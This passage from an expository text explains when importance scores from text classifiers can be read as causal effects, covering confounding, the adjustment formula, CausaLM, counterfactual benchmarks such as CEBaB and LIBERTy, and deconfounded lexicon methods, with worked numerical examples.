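# When explanations of text models can be read as causes: removing confounders and the assumptions this requires

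## Importance scores, causal effects and confounders

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories. Its makers collect texts whose categories they already know, and a learning procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches those categories as often as possible. The category can be a property of the text itself, such as whether an email is spam. It can also be a later event, called the *outcome*, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, predicted from its reviews, or whether readers clicked on an advert, predicted from its wording. If the outcome is an amount, such as sales, the program predicts a number instead of a category but otherwise works in much the same way.

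People who train models on outcomes often care less about the predictions than about the words behind them. *Deconfounded Lexicon Induction for Interpretable Social Science* (Pryzant, Shen and colleagues, 2018) gives typical questions: which words in a product description lead to greater sales, regardless of the item's price, and which words in a consumer complaint bring a speedy response, regardless of the product. Adding a phrase to every listing helps a seller if the phrase itself raises sales, but not if it merely tends to appear in descriptions of products that sell well anyway.

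An *importance score* measures how much a model relies on a word or other feature of the text. Researchers can use these scores to rank words for almost any trained model. A list of high-scoring words resembles a list of causes, and judging whether it is one requires both methods for explaining models and the statistics of cause and effect, which developed separately.

### Where importance scores come from

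In the simplest models, the weights are importance scores. A regression on words multiplies each word's count by a weight and adds the results to get a prediction, ignoring word order. The further a word's weight is from zero, the more the word changes the prediction.

Neural networks have no single weight per word, but many have an attention mechanism. This component gives each word in a text a share, with all the shares adding up to one, and uses the shares to average the network's internal representations of the words. Researchers have often taken a large share to mean an important word. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this interpretation and found it unreliable. In one negative film review, the network's attention fell heavily on "waste", but shifting it to very different words, including "was", barely changed the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019),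 in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the test had detached the shares from the parts of the network that compute them. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) still warns that attention-based scores can mislead, because they do not directly measure a word's influence on the output.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to work without access to the network's interior. It makes many copies of a text with words removed at random, records the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The small model's weights are the scores. They tried LIME on a classifier that told newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. One word the classifier relied on was "Posting", which appeared in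 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism class.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed a version in which the players are the features of a text and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for that text and its average prediction. A feature's share is the change in the expected prediction when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. The shares therefore add up exactly to the payoff. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

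LIME and SHAP are still standard tools. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026), for example, applies both, along with three other methods, to a classifier of medical abstracts. Methods like these assume that the more important a word is for a prediction, the more the model's output should change when someone removes or alters the word, as Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues explain in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (2022).

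Attention, LIME and SHAP all score words within one text. To get a list for a whole collection, researchers combine the scores that a word received across all its appearances. Pryzant and colleagues averaged each word's attention over a set of test texts and kept the highest-scoring words. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) point out in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* that scores for single texts are noisy. Summing them therefore favours frequent words, and "the" can collect enough small accidental scores to rank near the top. If the scores are averaged instead, a word that occurs only once in the collection can rank first because it happened to matter in that one text. So even as a description of the model, a top-fifty list depends partly on how the scores were combined.

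### Potential outcomes, confounders and adjustment

Statisticians define a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For example, we might ask whether a certain word in a paper's reviews affects the conference's decision. The *treatment*, T, is the thing whose effect is in question, here the presence of the word. The paper has two *potential outcomes*. Y(1) is the decision the conference would reach if the reviews contained the word, and Y(0) is the decision it would reach if they didn't. Each is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and the two may be the same. More generally, Y(t) is the outcome that would follow if the text were t.

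The *causal effect* of the word on this paper is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because the paper received only one set of reviews and the other decision never happened. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Researchers therefore tend to estimate the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over all papers.

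An obvious way to estimate that average is to take the acceptance rate of papers whose reviews contain the word and subtract the rate of those whose reviews do not. This estimate fails if the two groups already differed. A *confounder* is a common cause of the text and the outcome. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) gives the example of product reviews, where the treatment is positive wording and the outcome is whether a reader buys. If films are both praised and bought more often than books, praise will be correlated with purchases even if readers ignore it.

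The remedy is *adjustment*: compare only cases that share the same value of the confounder, then average the comparisons. With C for the confounder and c for each value it can take, the adjustment formula is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = Σ_c P(C = c) × ( E[Y | T = 1, C = c] − E[Y | T = 0, C = c] )

Within each group of papers that share, for example, a subject, the formula subtracts the average outcome without the word from the average outcome with it. It then averages these differences across the groups, weighting each group by its share of all papers.

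A researcher can count everything on the right side of the equation, but the left side includes outcomes that never happened, so equating the two requires assumptions. The strongest is *no unobserved confounding*, often called ignorability. Among cases with the same measured confounders, which text occurs must be independent of the potential outcomes, or (Y(0), Y(1)) ⊥ T | C. Feder and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with an online forum where posts carry a male or female icon and readers give likes. Suppose the icon is male by default, only experienced users change it, and experienced users write posts that people like more. Posts with a female icon will then get extra likes for reasons unrelated to the icon. An analyst can adjust for experience if the forum records it; otherwise, the formula will give a wrong estimate.

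*Overlap*, also called positivity, is the assumption that every kind of case could occur both with and without the treatment: 0 < P(T = 1 | C = c) < 1 for every c. If this fails for some c, one of the two averages inside the brackets has no cases to average.

Another condition is consistency, which links potential outcomes to recorded ones. If a paper's reviews did contain the word, the recorded decision is Y(1). Consistency fails when one label covers several different treatments. In the forum example, a red female icon and a blue one might have different effects, and then Y(1) has no single value unless someone has recorded the colour.

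The formula follows from these assumptions. The average of Y(1) over all papers equals the mean of its group averages, weighted by group size. Because there is no unobserved confounding, the papers in a group that had the word are representative of the whole group, so E[Y(1) | C = c] equals E[Y(1) | T = 1, C = c]. Consistency lets us replace Y(1) with the recorded outcome Y for these papers, and overlap guarantees that every group contains some of them. The same steps work for Y(0), and subtracting the two averages gives the formula.

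*Causal Foundation Models* (2026) describes this set of assumptions as the most common in causal inference generally. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) states ignorability and overlap for a treatment that is the presence of a linguistic feature. An experimenter who assigns the treatment by coin flip gets both by design, but reviewers don't choose their words at random, so neither is guaranteed for reviews.

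### A word that predicts acceptance and does nothing

Suppose a conference receives 200 submissions, 100 in subject A and 100 in subject B, and accepts 60% of the A papers and 30% of the B papers. The word "gan" (short for generative adversarial network, a kind of model that generates images and other data) appears in the reviews of 80 A papers and 10 B papers. The word comes from a classifier of real peer reviews examined in *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?* (Fytas, Rizos and Specia, 2021). Suppose also that the word has no effect on any decision and is linked to acceptance only through the subject.

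| | Reviews contain "gan" | Reviews do not contain "gan" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject A | 48 of 80 accepted (60%) | 12 of 20 accepted (60%) |
| Subject B | 3 of 10 accepted (30%) | 27 of 90 accepted (30%) |
| All papers | 51 of 90 accepted (56.7%) | 39 of 110 accepted (35.5%) |

Across all papers, acceptance is about 21 percentage points higher when the reviews contain the word, but within each subject the difference is zero. Each subject makes up half of the submissions, so the adjustment formula gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0, which is correct. Overlap holds because each subject has some papers whose reviews contain the word and some whose reviews don't. The assumption about the subject rules out any other confounder.

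Suppose we train a classifier on these papers with the reviews as its only input and, for simplicity, "gan" as the only word it can use. Its best prediction is a 56.7% chance of acceptance when the word is present and 35.5% when it is absent. The word is important by both deletion and SHAP. Deleting "gan" from a review lowers the predicted chance by 21 percentage points. The average prediction is 45%, so SHAP gives the word's presence a score of plus 11.7 points and its absence minus 9.5.

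The word "gan" gets its importance score because it indicates the paper's subject. Of the 90 papers with "gan" in their reviews, 80 belong to subject A, compared with only 20 of the 110 without it. A classifier with a full vocabulary might divide the importance among several words, since "generative" and "adversarial" would indicate the same subject, and "gan" itself could rank lower. But some words that indicate the subject will rank high as long as the subject helps to predict acceptance and the classifier has no other source of information about the subject.

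The pattern also appears in real word lists. Pryzant and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression to predict enrolment from course descriptions at Stanford University, and its ten highest-scoring words included "programming", "chemical", "clinical" and "prerequisites". Adding these words to the description of a medieval poetry seminar would do little to raise enrolment.

In the invented conference, confounding is easy to remove by adding the subject as an input. The best prediction is then 60% for every A paper and 30% for every B paper, whatever the reviews contain, so the regression weight on "gan" falls to zero. But real reviews contain thousands of different words, and some of them will still improve the prediction after the subject is added. Can a researcher who has controlled for the subject read the remaining scores as causes?

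## Explaining the model and explaining the outcome

People read two different claims into a list of important words. The claim about the model is that a word changes what the model outputs, and the claim about the outcome is that it changes what happens in the world. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring program marks women down needs the claim about the model, while a seller deciding how to word a listing needs the one about the outcome.

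### One conference, two words

At the invented conference, "gan" affects the model and nothing else: deleting it changes the classifier's prediction but not the conference's decision.

For the opposite case, suppose that the word "rigorous" in a review sways the conference committee and raises a paper's chance of acceptance by 15 points in either subject. Subject A still has the higher acceptance rate, but reviewers now use the word mostly for papers in subject B. As before, suppose there is no other confounder.

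| | Reviews contain "rigorous" | Reviews do not contain "rigorous" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject A | 13 of 20 accepted (65%) | 40 of 80 accepted (50%) |
| Subject B | 32 of 80 accepted (40%) | 5 of 20 accepted (25%) |
| All papers | 45 of 100 accepted (45%) | 45 of 100 accepted (45%) |

A classifier with "rigorous" as its only input predicts a 45% chance of acceptance whether or not the word is present, so the word's importance score is zero. The word's positive effect and the lower acceptance rate in subject B cancel out. Exact cancellation would be unlikely, but partial cancellation is enough to move an effective word far down the list.

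### Testing a claim about the model

Claims about the model are much easier to check, because the fundamental problem of causal inference does not arise. Anyone with access to a classifier can run it on a text, delete a word and run it again. If we treat the model's prediction as the outcome, the tester observes both potential outcomes, and the difference between them is the effect of deleting the word. The test needs no assumption about confounders, because the tester decides whether the word is there.

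Importance scores often fail this test. *ICE* (2026) tested them by deleting words from English texts in 56 settings, and in 18 the scores did worse than chance. Most of the failures came from gradient scores, which measure how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in a word's numerical form. These scores ranked function words at the start of sentences highest and missed the words that mattered for the task. On one dataset, *ICE* also found no correlation between how well an explanation agreed with human judgement and how well it described the model, so an explanation that looks sensible may still be wrong about the model.

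Confounding comes back when the feature is a concept, such as politeness or topic, because there may be no single word to delete. If a politician's name is removed from an article, a classifier can probably still identify the politician from the remaining text. Without an edited version of each text, an analyst has to compare the model's outputs on texts with and without the concept, and those texts will differ in other ways too.

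*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that judges whether news articles are positive or negative. Suppose we want to know whether adjectives drive its decisions. Commentators choose harsher adjectives for politicians they oppose, so harsh adjectives and particular politicians tend to appear in the same articles. The classifier could be responding to the adjectives, the politicians or both. The politician is therefore a confounder, even though the outcome being explained is only a program's output.

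### How CausaLM works

CausaLM was an early attempt to solve this problem. It starts with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the news example, arrows run from the two concepts (adjectives and political figure) to the text, from the text to its numerical representation inside the model, and from there to the prediction. A dashed line between the concepts marks a possible hidden common cause.

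The ideal experiment would be to rewrite each article without the adjectives and change nothing else. Feder and colleagues judged that the language models of the time could rarely do this, so they altered the representation of the text instead.

The representation comes from BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers for other programs to classify. BERT originally learned by guessing hidden words and judging whether one sentence followed another. CausaLM continues this training with two extra tasks. One is to predict the *control concept*, the suspected confounder, which BERT should remember. The other is to predict the treated concept, which BERT should forget. Training minimises the total

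L = L_words + L_sentences + L_control − λ × L_treated

Each L is the error on one task, and λ sets the weight on forgetting. Because of the minus sign, BERT lowers the total by making the treated concept hard to predict. A small classifier attached to BERT is trained at the same time to detect that concept, so BERT has to remove the information the classifier uses. This should leave a *counterfactual representation*, close to what BERT would have produced for a text without the concept.

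The last step is to train one sentiment classifier on the ordinary representation and another on the altered one, then run both on the same texts. For each text, CausaLM adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. If one classifier gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the sum is 0.6. The average of these sums over all texts is the estimated effect of the concept on the model. It is only an estimate because the true effect is the difference between a single classifier's outputs on two different texts.

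Adjectives were convenient for testing because a program can delete them ("a lovely table" becomes "a table") and measure the true effect on the predictions. On a set of reviews, this effect was 0.397, and CausaLM estimated 0.385. A plain comparison of texts with and without the concept gave 0.01. These figures somewhat overstate CausaLM's advantage, because the plain comparison averages the predictions before subtracting, so rises and falls cancel, while the other two figures come from adding up the absolute change for each text.

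CausaLM was less accurate on small effects. To test it on a mood classifier, Feder and colleagues built 33,738 sentences from templates and swapped the names and pronouns in them. When neither gender nor race was correlated with mood, the true effect of gender was 0.086 and CausaLM's estimate was 0.125. The true effect of race was 0.014 and the estimate was 0.046, more than three times as large. Still, a rival method that erased the concept without protecting any others gave estimates of 0.313 for gender and 0.591 for race.

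All of this depends on the causal graph, because although Feder and colleagues could check that BERT's representations had lost most of the information about the treated concept and kept the information about the control concepts, no such check can detect a confounder missing from the graph. CausaLM also can't replace one value of a concept with another, so it can estimate the effect of removing information about gender but not the effect of changing a woman in the text to a man.

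### Writing the missing text

The alternative is to write the counterfactual text. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit was meant to change one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep the rest, and the edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people then rated each text from one to five stars. In a toy example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter gets four stars, and the same review with a friendly waiter gets five.

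These pairs of texts make it possible to measure both kinds of effect. If x is the original review, x′ the edited one, f the model's prediction and r the human rating, then

effect on the model = f(x′) − f(x)

effect on the rating = r(x′) − r(x)

Abraham and colleagues graded CausaLM and five other explanation methods against the effect on the model. Most of the methods did not beat a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of concepts and uses the model's prediction for that review.

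Because human editors are expensive, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, used ChatGPT instead, instructing it to change one concept and hold the confounding concepts fixed. They tested this on CEBaB with 24 kinds of change and five sentiment models, and measured error as the distance from the effect estimated from human edits. ChatGPT's average error was 0.32, or 0.30 with three worked examples in the prompt. A small model trained on human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. The best *matching* method, which looks up a similar existing review instead of writing one, was up to a thousand times faster but had an error of 0.52. Picking a review at random from those with the desired value of the concept gave an error of 0.66.

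Gat and colleagues call a method *order-faithful* if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger average effect on the model. They also proved that methods that approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, while methods that use only observed data are not guaranteed to be. To prove the second part, they start with any situation and add a hidden confounder that reverses the order of two effects without changing the observed texts. A method that uses only those texts must give the same ranking in both situations, so it is wrong in at least one.

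The positive half holds only if the model's predictions for the approximate counterfactuals have the same average as its predictions for the true ones would. Nobody could fully check this on CEBaB, because its reference texts were one group of people's guesses about what a reviewer would have written.

### LIBERTy

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoided the guessing by designing the process that produces the texts. In the benchmark's three datasets, a model predicts violence at work from interviews with nurses, a disease from forum posts about symptoms, and the quality of a job applicant from a personal statement. For each dataset, they wrote a causal graph and an equation with random noise for every concept. GPT-4o then turned the concept values into a text, using a given persona and template, at a setting meant to produce the same text every time.

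To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, keep all the noise the same, use the equations to recalculate every concept further down the graph, and have GPT-4o write the text again. In the nurse interviews, race influences licence type, department and seniority, so changing race can change those too.

This reversed the earlier ranking. Across the three datasets and five models, the best matching method, which measures similarity with a network trained to predict the outcome, had an average error of 0.34, compared with 0.55 for counterfactuals written by a language model. When the task was to say which of two changes affected the model more, matching was right 74% of the time and the language model 49%, which is about chance.

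Toker and colleagues think the language model did well on CEBaB because it edits as people do, by changing as little as possible, and minimal edits score well there. In LIBERTy, changing one concept often changes others, and a minimal edit misses those changes. Putting causal information in the prompt didn't help much. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the job-applicant texts and describe the most causally informed one as the best, but in their own results it comes third, with an error of 0.57. A prompt that just said to keep every other concept fixed had an error of 0.54. Matching had the advantage of a pool of texts generated by the same process as the test texts, which someone explaining a real model may not have.

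Because the equations are known, LIBERTy also gives the effect of each concept on the simulated outcome. Here are the figures for violence at work, where larger numbers mean larger effects:

| | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on Qwen-2.5, trained on this data | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 |
| Effect on GPT-4o, not trained on it | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 |
| Effect on the simulated outcome | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 |

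A perfect explanation of GPT-4o would rank race as the most influential of the three factors and age as the least. In the simulated hospital, however, race has the smallest effect, and the effect of age is nearly four times as large as it is in GPT-4o. The factors rank in the same order in Qwen-2.5 as in the hospital, but the effect of race is more than 40% larger in Qwen-2.5.

In the disease data, every symptom can affect the model's diagnosis, but none affects the disease itself, because the disease causes the symptoms. If someone edits the headache out of a forum post, the model may revise its diagnosis, but the patient still has the same disease. Toker and colleagues state that an explanation is faithful or unfaithful to a model, and that the model may have learned real causes or spurious correlations.

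### When a model can tell us about the world

Explaining a model better, then, isn't enough to learn about outcomes. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish *model audit*, which studies a model to check it, from *scientific inference*, which studies a model to learn about the world. An auditor can examine anything the model does, but a scientist can use only those features of its behaviour that correspond to something in the process that generated the data.

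In a simple regression, each part of the model corresponds to something in the world. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of predicting Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades from their grades in Portuguese, where each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 of a point more in mathematics. A neural network that uses all the available information about the pupils cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its individual weights corresponds to anything about pupils. They argue that the network as a whole still represents something. If training minimises squared error, the best possible model outputs m(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among cases with features x, and a well-trained network comes close to it.

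From this they derive five steps:

1. State the question as a quantity, such as the average mathematics grade of pupils with a given Portuguese grade.
2. Show that the best possible model, together with knowledge of how the features are distributed, would determine that quantity.
3. Find a calculation that extracts it from a model, and whose answer changes only slightly when the model does.
4. Carry out the calculation on the real model with the available data.
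5. Work out how uncertain the answer is, given that both the model and the data are imperfect.

In the grades example, the calculation averages the network's predictions over pupils who share a Portuguese grade. The resulting estimate was fairly certain for grades between 8 and 17 and very uncertain outside that range, where there were few pupils. Even here, the full confidence interval requires the untestable assumption that the learning procedure would arrive at the best model on average.

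By this standard, the 21 points that "gan" adds to the classifier's prediction are accurate information about the world, because they match a real difference in acceptance rates. But it is a mistake to call that difference an effect. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that ordinary predictive models represent only associations, and that a causal reading needs experimental data or strong assumptions that the data can't test.

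They also name a case where the causal reading works. *Partial dependence* is the model's average prediction when someone sets one feature to a chosen value in every case and leaves the other features as they are. With t for the chosen value, c_i for the confounder in case i, and n cases,

PD(t) = (1/n) × Σ_i m(t, c_i)

For the best possible model, PD(t) equals Σ_c P(C = c) × E[Y | T = t, C = c], so PD(1) − PD(0) is the right-hand side of the adjustment formula. This difference is the causal effect if the other inputs include every confounder and nothing that the treatment influences.

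If we give the classifier each paper's subject and whether the word "rigorous" is present, its best predictions are the four percentages in the table. Setting the word to "present" for all 200 papers gives an average prediction of 52.5%, the midpoint of 65% and 40%. Setting it to "absent" gives 37.5%. The difference of 15 points is the true effect. But if we average the same model's predictions separately over the papers that actually have the word and those that don't, we get 45% for both groups, a difference of zero. Both differences are correct. The 15 points are the word's effect on a paper's chance of acceptance, while the zero means that papers with the word are accepted no more often than papers without it.

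*Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that averages of the second kind mix the effects of correlated features, even when the feature being examined has no predictive power. For example, even if a model uses the subject as an input and makes no use of the word "gan", its predictions will still average 21 points higher for papers with the word, because most of those papers are in subject A.

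### The case for never reading beyond the model

Some people reject the whole exercise. Freiesleben and colleagues report that some philosophers regard the numbers inside such models as only tools for prediction, while others argue that science should use only models in which every part has a meaning.

The sceptics have a good case. Training rewards accuracy, and two equally accurate models can rely on different words, so an explanation of either may reflect an accident of training. Explaining a model by varying one feature also runs into a dilemma. If the explainer keeps the feature's links with the others, the result mixes their effects, as "gan" has just shown. If the explainer breaks the links, the model has to make predictions for combinations that may never occur, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that importance scores from shuffled data can then be highly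 misleading. (Shapley values have troubles of their own with related features.)

The strongest objection to reading explanations of text models as causes is that the causal conclusions seem to rest entirely on the causal assumptions. A researcher who knows that the data include every confounder can apply the adjustment formula without explaining any model. Explaining a model also won't show whether the data include every confounder.

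That last point is hard to dispute, but it doesn't support a ban. A researcher can fill in the formula by counting papers when there are only one word and two subjects, but with thousands of words and a finely divided subject, most cells in the table would be empty, and a model is a reasonable way to estimate the missing averages. Accidents of training are also less of a worry once someone has stated the quantity to be estimated, because two models that both come close to the best possible one must nearly agree on partial dependence, even though their attention shares may differ. Impossible combinations arise only where overlap fails.

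A causal reading can be legitimate if the researcher says which quantity the number estimates, gives the model the confounders and defends the assumptions. The sceptics are therefore wrong to say "never", but they are right about the usual word list, which comes from a model that sees only the text and whose scores correspond to no stated causal quantity. Each requirement is harder to meet with text than in the grades example, because people ask about politeness or tone while the model receives words. Deconfounded lexicons, lists of words that predict the outcome beyond what the measured confounders predict, are one attempt to account for confounders. From here on, "effect" means the effect on the outcome.

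## How confounders are removed from a text model

Pryzant and colleagues introduced deconfounded lexicons in 2018. They wrote a formula for how much a list of words improves prediction beyond what the confounders already predict. They then built two kinds of neural network to find words that improve it, and compared the networks with methods social scientists already used.

### The informativeness coefficient

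Let L be the lexicon and L(T) the words from it that appear in a text T. The *informativeness coefficient* is

I(L) = E[ Var( E[Y | L(T), C] | C ) ]

The innermost term, E[Y | L(T), C], is the best prediction of the outcome from the lexicon words and the confounders together. The variance measures how much that prediction differs among cases with the same confounders, where only the words can change it. The outer E averages this variance over all cases. Words that only reveal a paper's subject score zero, because they don't change the prediction within a subject.

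An equivalent form is easier to calculate:

I(L) = E[(Y − E[Y | C])²] − E[(Y − E[Y | L(T), C])²]

This is the squared error of the best prediction from the confounders alone, minus the error that remains once the words are added. The two forms agree because, among cases with the same confounders, the total spread of the outcome equals the spread of the predictions plus the remaining error. (In both of the 2018 papers that use this formula, the two error terms stand in reverse order, which would make I(L) negative for every useful lexicon. *Making Causal Inferences with Text*, a later summary by the same researchers, has them the right way round.)

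Suppose that within one subject, half the reviews contain a certain word. The conference accepts 60% of the papers whose reviews contain it and 40% of the others. If we ignore the word, the best prediction is 0.5 for every paper, and the squared error is always 0.5² = 0.25. If we use the word, the best predictions are 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared error for a prediction of 0.6 is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and it is the same for 0.4. So I(L) = 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. The first formula gives the same answer, since both predictions are 0.1 from their mean and 0.1² = 0.01.

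The coefficient turns a gap of 20 percentage points into 0.01 because it squares the gap. For a single word within one subject, I(L) = d² × p × (1 − p), where d is the gap and p is the share of reviews with the word. Squaring also removes the sign. If the conference accepted 40% of the papers with the word and 60% of the others, I(L) would still be 0.01, so a writer can't tell from a high coefficient whether to use the word or avoid it.

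I(L) also cannot determine how long the lexicon should be. Adding words never makes the best possible prediction worse, so the whole vocabulary always gets the highest value. Pryzant and colleagues therefore compare only lexicons of the same size.

Statisticians call this quantity LOCO, for "leave out covariates". Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, point out a further weakness, which they call correlation bias. In a linear model, I(L) equals β²γ², where β is the word's weight and γ² is the variation in the word that the confounders can't predict. The better the confounders predict the word, the smaller γ² and I(L) become, even if β stays the same.

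In the invented conference, the word "rigorous" raises acceptance by 15 points in both subjects and appears in 20% of the reviews in subject A and 80% of those in subject B. Its coefficient is 0.15² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0036. The coefficient would be 0.0056 if the word appeared in half the reviews in each subject, and only 0.0004 if it appeared in 2% and 98%, although the effect is 15 points in all three cases. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) explains that the drop occurs because LOCO retrains the model without the variable, and the retrained model uses the correlated predictors instead. Verdinelli and Wasserman propose measuring instead how much the error would fall if the words and the confounders were independent, but this is harder to estimate and gives wider confidence intervals.

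To estimate I(L), a researcher fits one regression on the confounders and another on the confounders plus the lexicon words, then compares their errors on new texts. Fytas and colleagues did this for peer reviews, using the abstract's text as a proxy for the paper's subject. For categorical outcomes, researchers usually replace squared error with cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defines the quantity for any such measure of error. A plain regression gives each word a single weight for all cases. If a word raised acceptance by 20 points in one subject and lowered it by 20 in another, the true I(L) would be positive, but the regressions could estimate it as zero.

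Pryzant and colleagues show that, under assumptions discussed in the next section, the coefficient of the whole text measures the strength of the text's causal effect. But the formula doesn't provide a practical way to find a good lexicon, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words contains far too many lists of 150 to try them all. Researchers instead train one model that controls for the confounders and take the words with the highest importance scores.

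### Adjusting, residualizing and erasing

"Controlling for the confounders" can mean several different operations, and they don't give the same answer.

Adjustment in a regression means adding the confounder as an input next to the words. Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, give the standard formula for what goes wrong without it. Suppose that

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + error

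where x is the presence of a word and z is the confounder. A regression that omits z gives the word a weight of β₁ + β₂δ, where δ is the difference in the average z between texts with the word and texts without it.

At the invented conference, let z be 1 for subject A and 0 for subject B. The word "gan" has no effect, its δ is 80/90 − 20/110 = 0.707, and being in subject A raises acceptance by 0.30. Its weight is 0 + 0.30 × 0.707 = 0.212, the same 21 points as before. For "rigorous", the effect is 0.15, δ is −0.6, and being in subject A raises acceptance by 0.25, so the weight is 0.15 + 0.25 × (−0.6) = 0. With the subject as an input, the weights are 0 for "gan" and 0.15 for "rigorous", which are the true effects.

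*Residualizing* takes two steps. A first model predicts the outcome from the confounders, and a second uses the text to predict the residual, which is the difference between the actual outcome and the first model's prediction. This method can underestimate a word's effect. The conference accepts 53% of the papers in subject A and 37% of those in subject B. After we subtract these rates, papers with "rigorous" have an average residual of +4.8 points and the others −4.8. The gap of 9.6 points is smaller than the word's actual effect of 15 points.

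The missing points were lost in the first step, which estimates the difference between subjects at 16 points. The subject really contributes 25, but "rigorous" appears mostly in subject B and narrows the gap. The second step can't recover the lost points. The solution is to residualize the word as well, by subtracting from each paper's 0 or 1 the share of reviews in its subject that contain "rigorous". Regressing one residual on the other then gives exactly 15 points.

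Erasing aims to produce an *encoding* of the text, the list of numbers that a network computes from it, from which nobody can work out the confounder. This is a much stronger requirement. Since "rigorous" appears mostly in one subject, anyone who can tell from the encoding whether the word was there can also make a good guess at the subject. An encoding with no information about the subject therefore can't show whether the word was there, even though the word has an effect.

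Here is what each operation gives when the word in question is the only one available:

| | "gan" (true effect 0) | "rigorous" (true effect +15 points) |
|---|---|---|
| No control | +21.2 | 0 |
| Adjusting | 0 | +15 |
| Residualizing the outcome only | 0 | +9.6 |
| Residualizing the outcome and the word | 0 | +15 |
| Erasing the subject from the encoding | word lost | word lost |

Every kind of control handles the false positive "gan", but they differ in how they treat "rigorous", a word that has an effect and is also correlated with the confounder. The two networks from 2018 are based on residualizing and erasing.

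### Deep residualization

The *deep residualization* network has four parts:

1. A small network predicts the outcome from the confounders alone. Call this preliminary prediction Ŷ′.
2. Another part turns the text into an encoding e. One version starts from word counts. The other reads the words in order and combines them with attention.
3. A further network takes e and Ŷ′ together and produces the final prediction, Ŷ.
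4. Training reduces the errors of both predictions. The error of Ŷ′ adjusts only the confounder network, while the error of Ŷ adjusts everything.

The text can lower the final error only by adding information that Ŷ′ lacks. Unlike ordinary residualizing, this method doesn't fix the first step before the second begins. In the "rigorous" example, the last network could multiply Ŷ′ by about 1.56, which would restore the subject's 25 points and keep the word's full 15. With many confounders, a single multiplication may not be enough, but the final error also trains the confounder network, so Ŷ′ itself can shift, although training isn't guaranteed to reach the right solution.

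The next step is to extract the important words from the trained network. The attention version scores each word by its average attention, a measure that is open to doubt. In the word-count version, each word has its own column of weights in the first layer, and its score is the sum of their absolute values. Pryzant and colleagues reason that an important word needs large weights to affect e. But later layers can cancel the effect of large weights, and taking absolute values discards their signs, so a word that lowers the outcome can rank as high as one that raises it.

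### Adversarial selection

*Adversarial selection* is meant to produce an encoding, e, that predicts the outcome but not the confounders. The text goes through the same kind of encoder, and several small networks then use e to predict the outcome and each confounder.

The important component is a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the networks that predict the confounders. A gradient gives the direction in which to change each internal number to reduce an error. When the model makes predictions, the layer passes e on unchanged. During training, it multiplies the gradients that flow back to the encoder by −1. The confounder networks therefore improve at their task while the encoder changes in whatever way makes that task harder. If L_t is the error on the outcome and L_c the error on the confounders, training in effect adjusts the encoder to minimise

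L_e = L_t − L_c

The minus sign in this model's training removes the confounder. CausaLM's training uses a similar minus sign to remove the treated concept while protecting the suspected confounder. Pryzant and colleagues extract the words from this model in the same way as before.

The word "rigorous" would do badly here because it reveals the subject, which raises L_e, and doesn't lower L_t. It doesn't lower L_t because the part of the model that predicts the outcome receives only the encoding, and papers with and without the word have the same acceptance rate when all subjects are pooled.

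Adversarial training often doesn't fully remove a confounder either. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, which they inferred from dialect. The data were balanced, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. By the end of training, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, so the encodings appeared to contain no information about it. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same encodings, it recovered race with 56.0% accuracy. A classifier reached 59.7% on tweets that were not used in the adversarial training.

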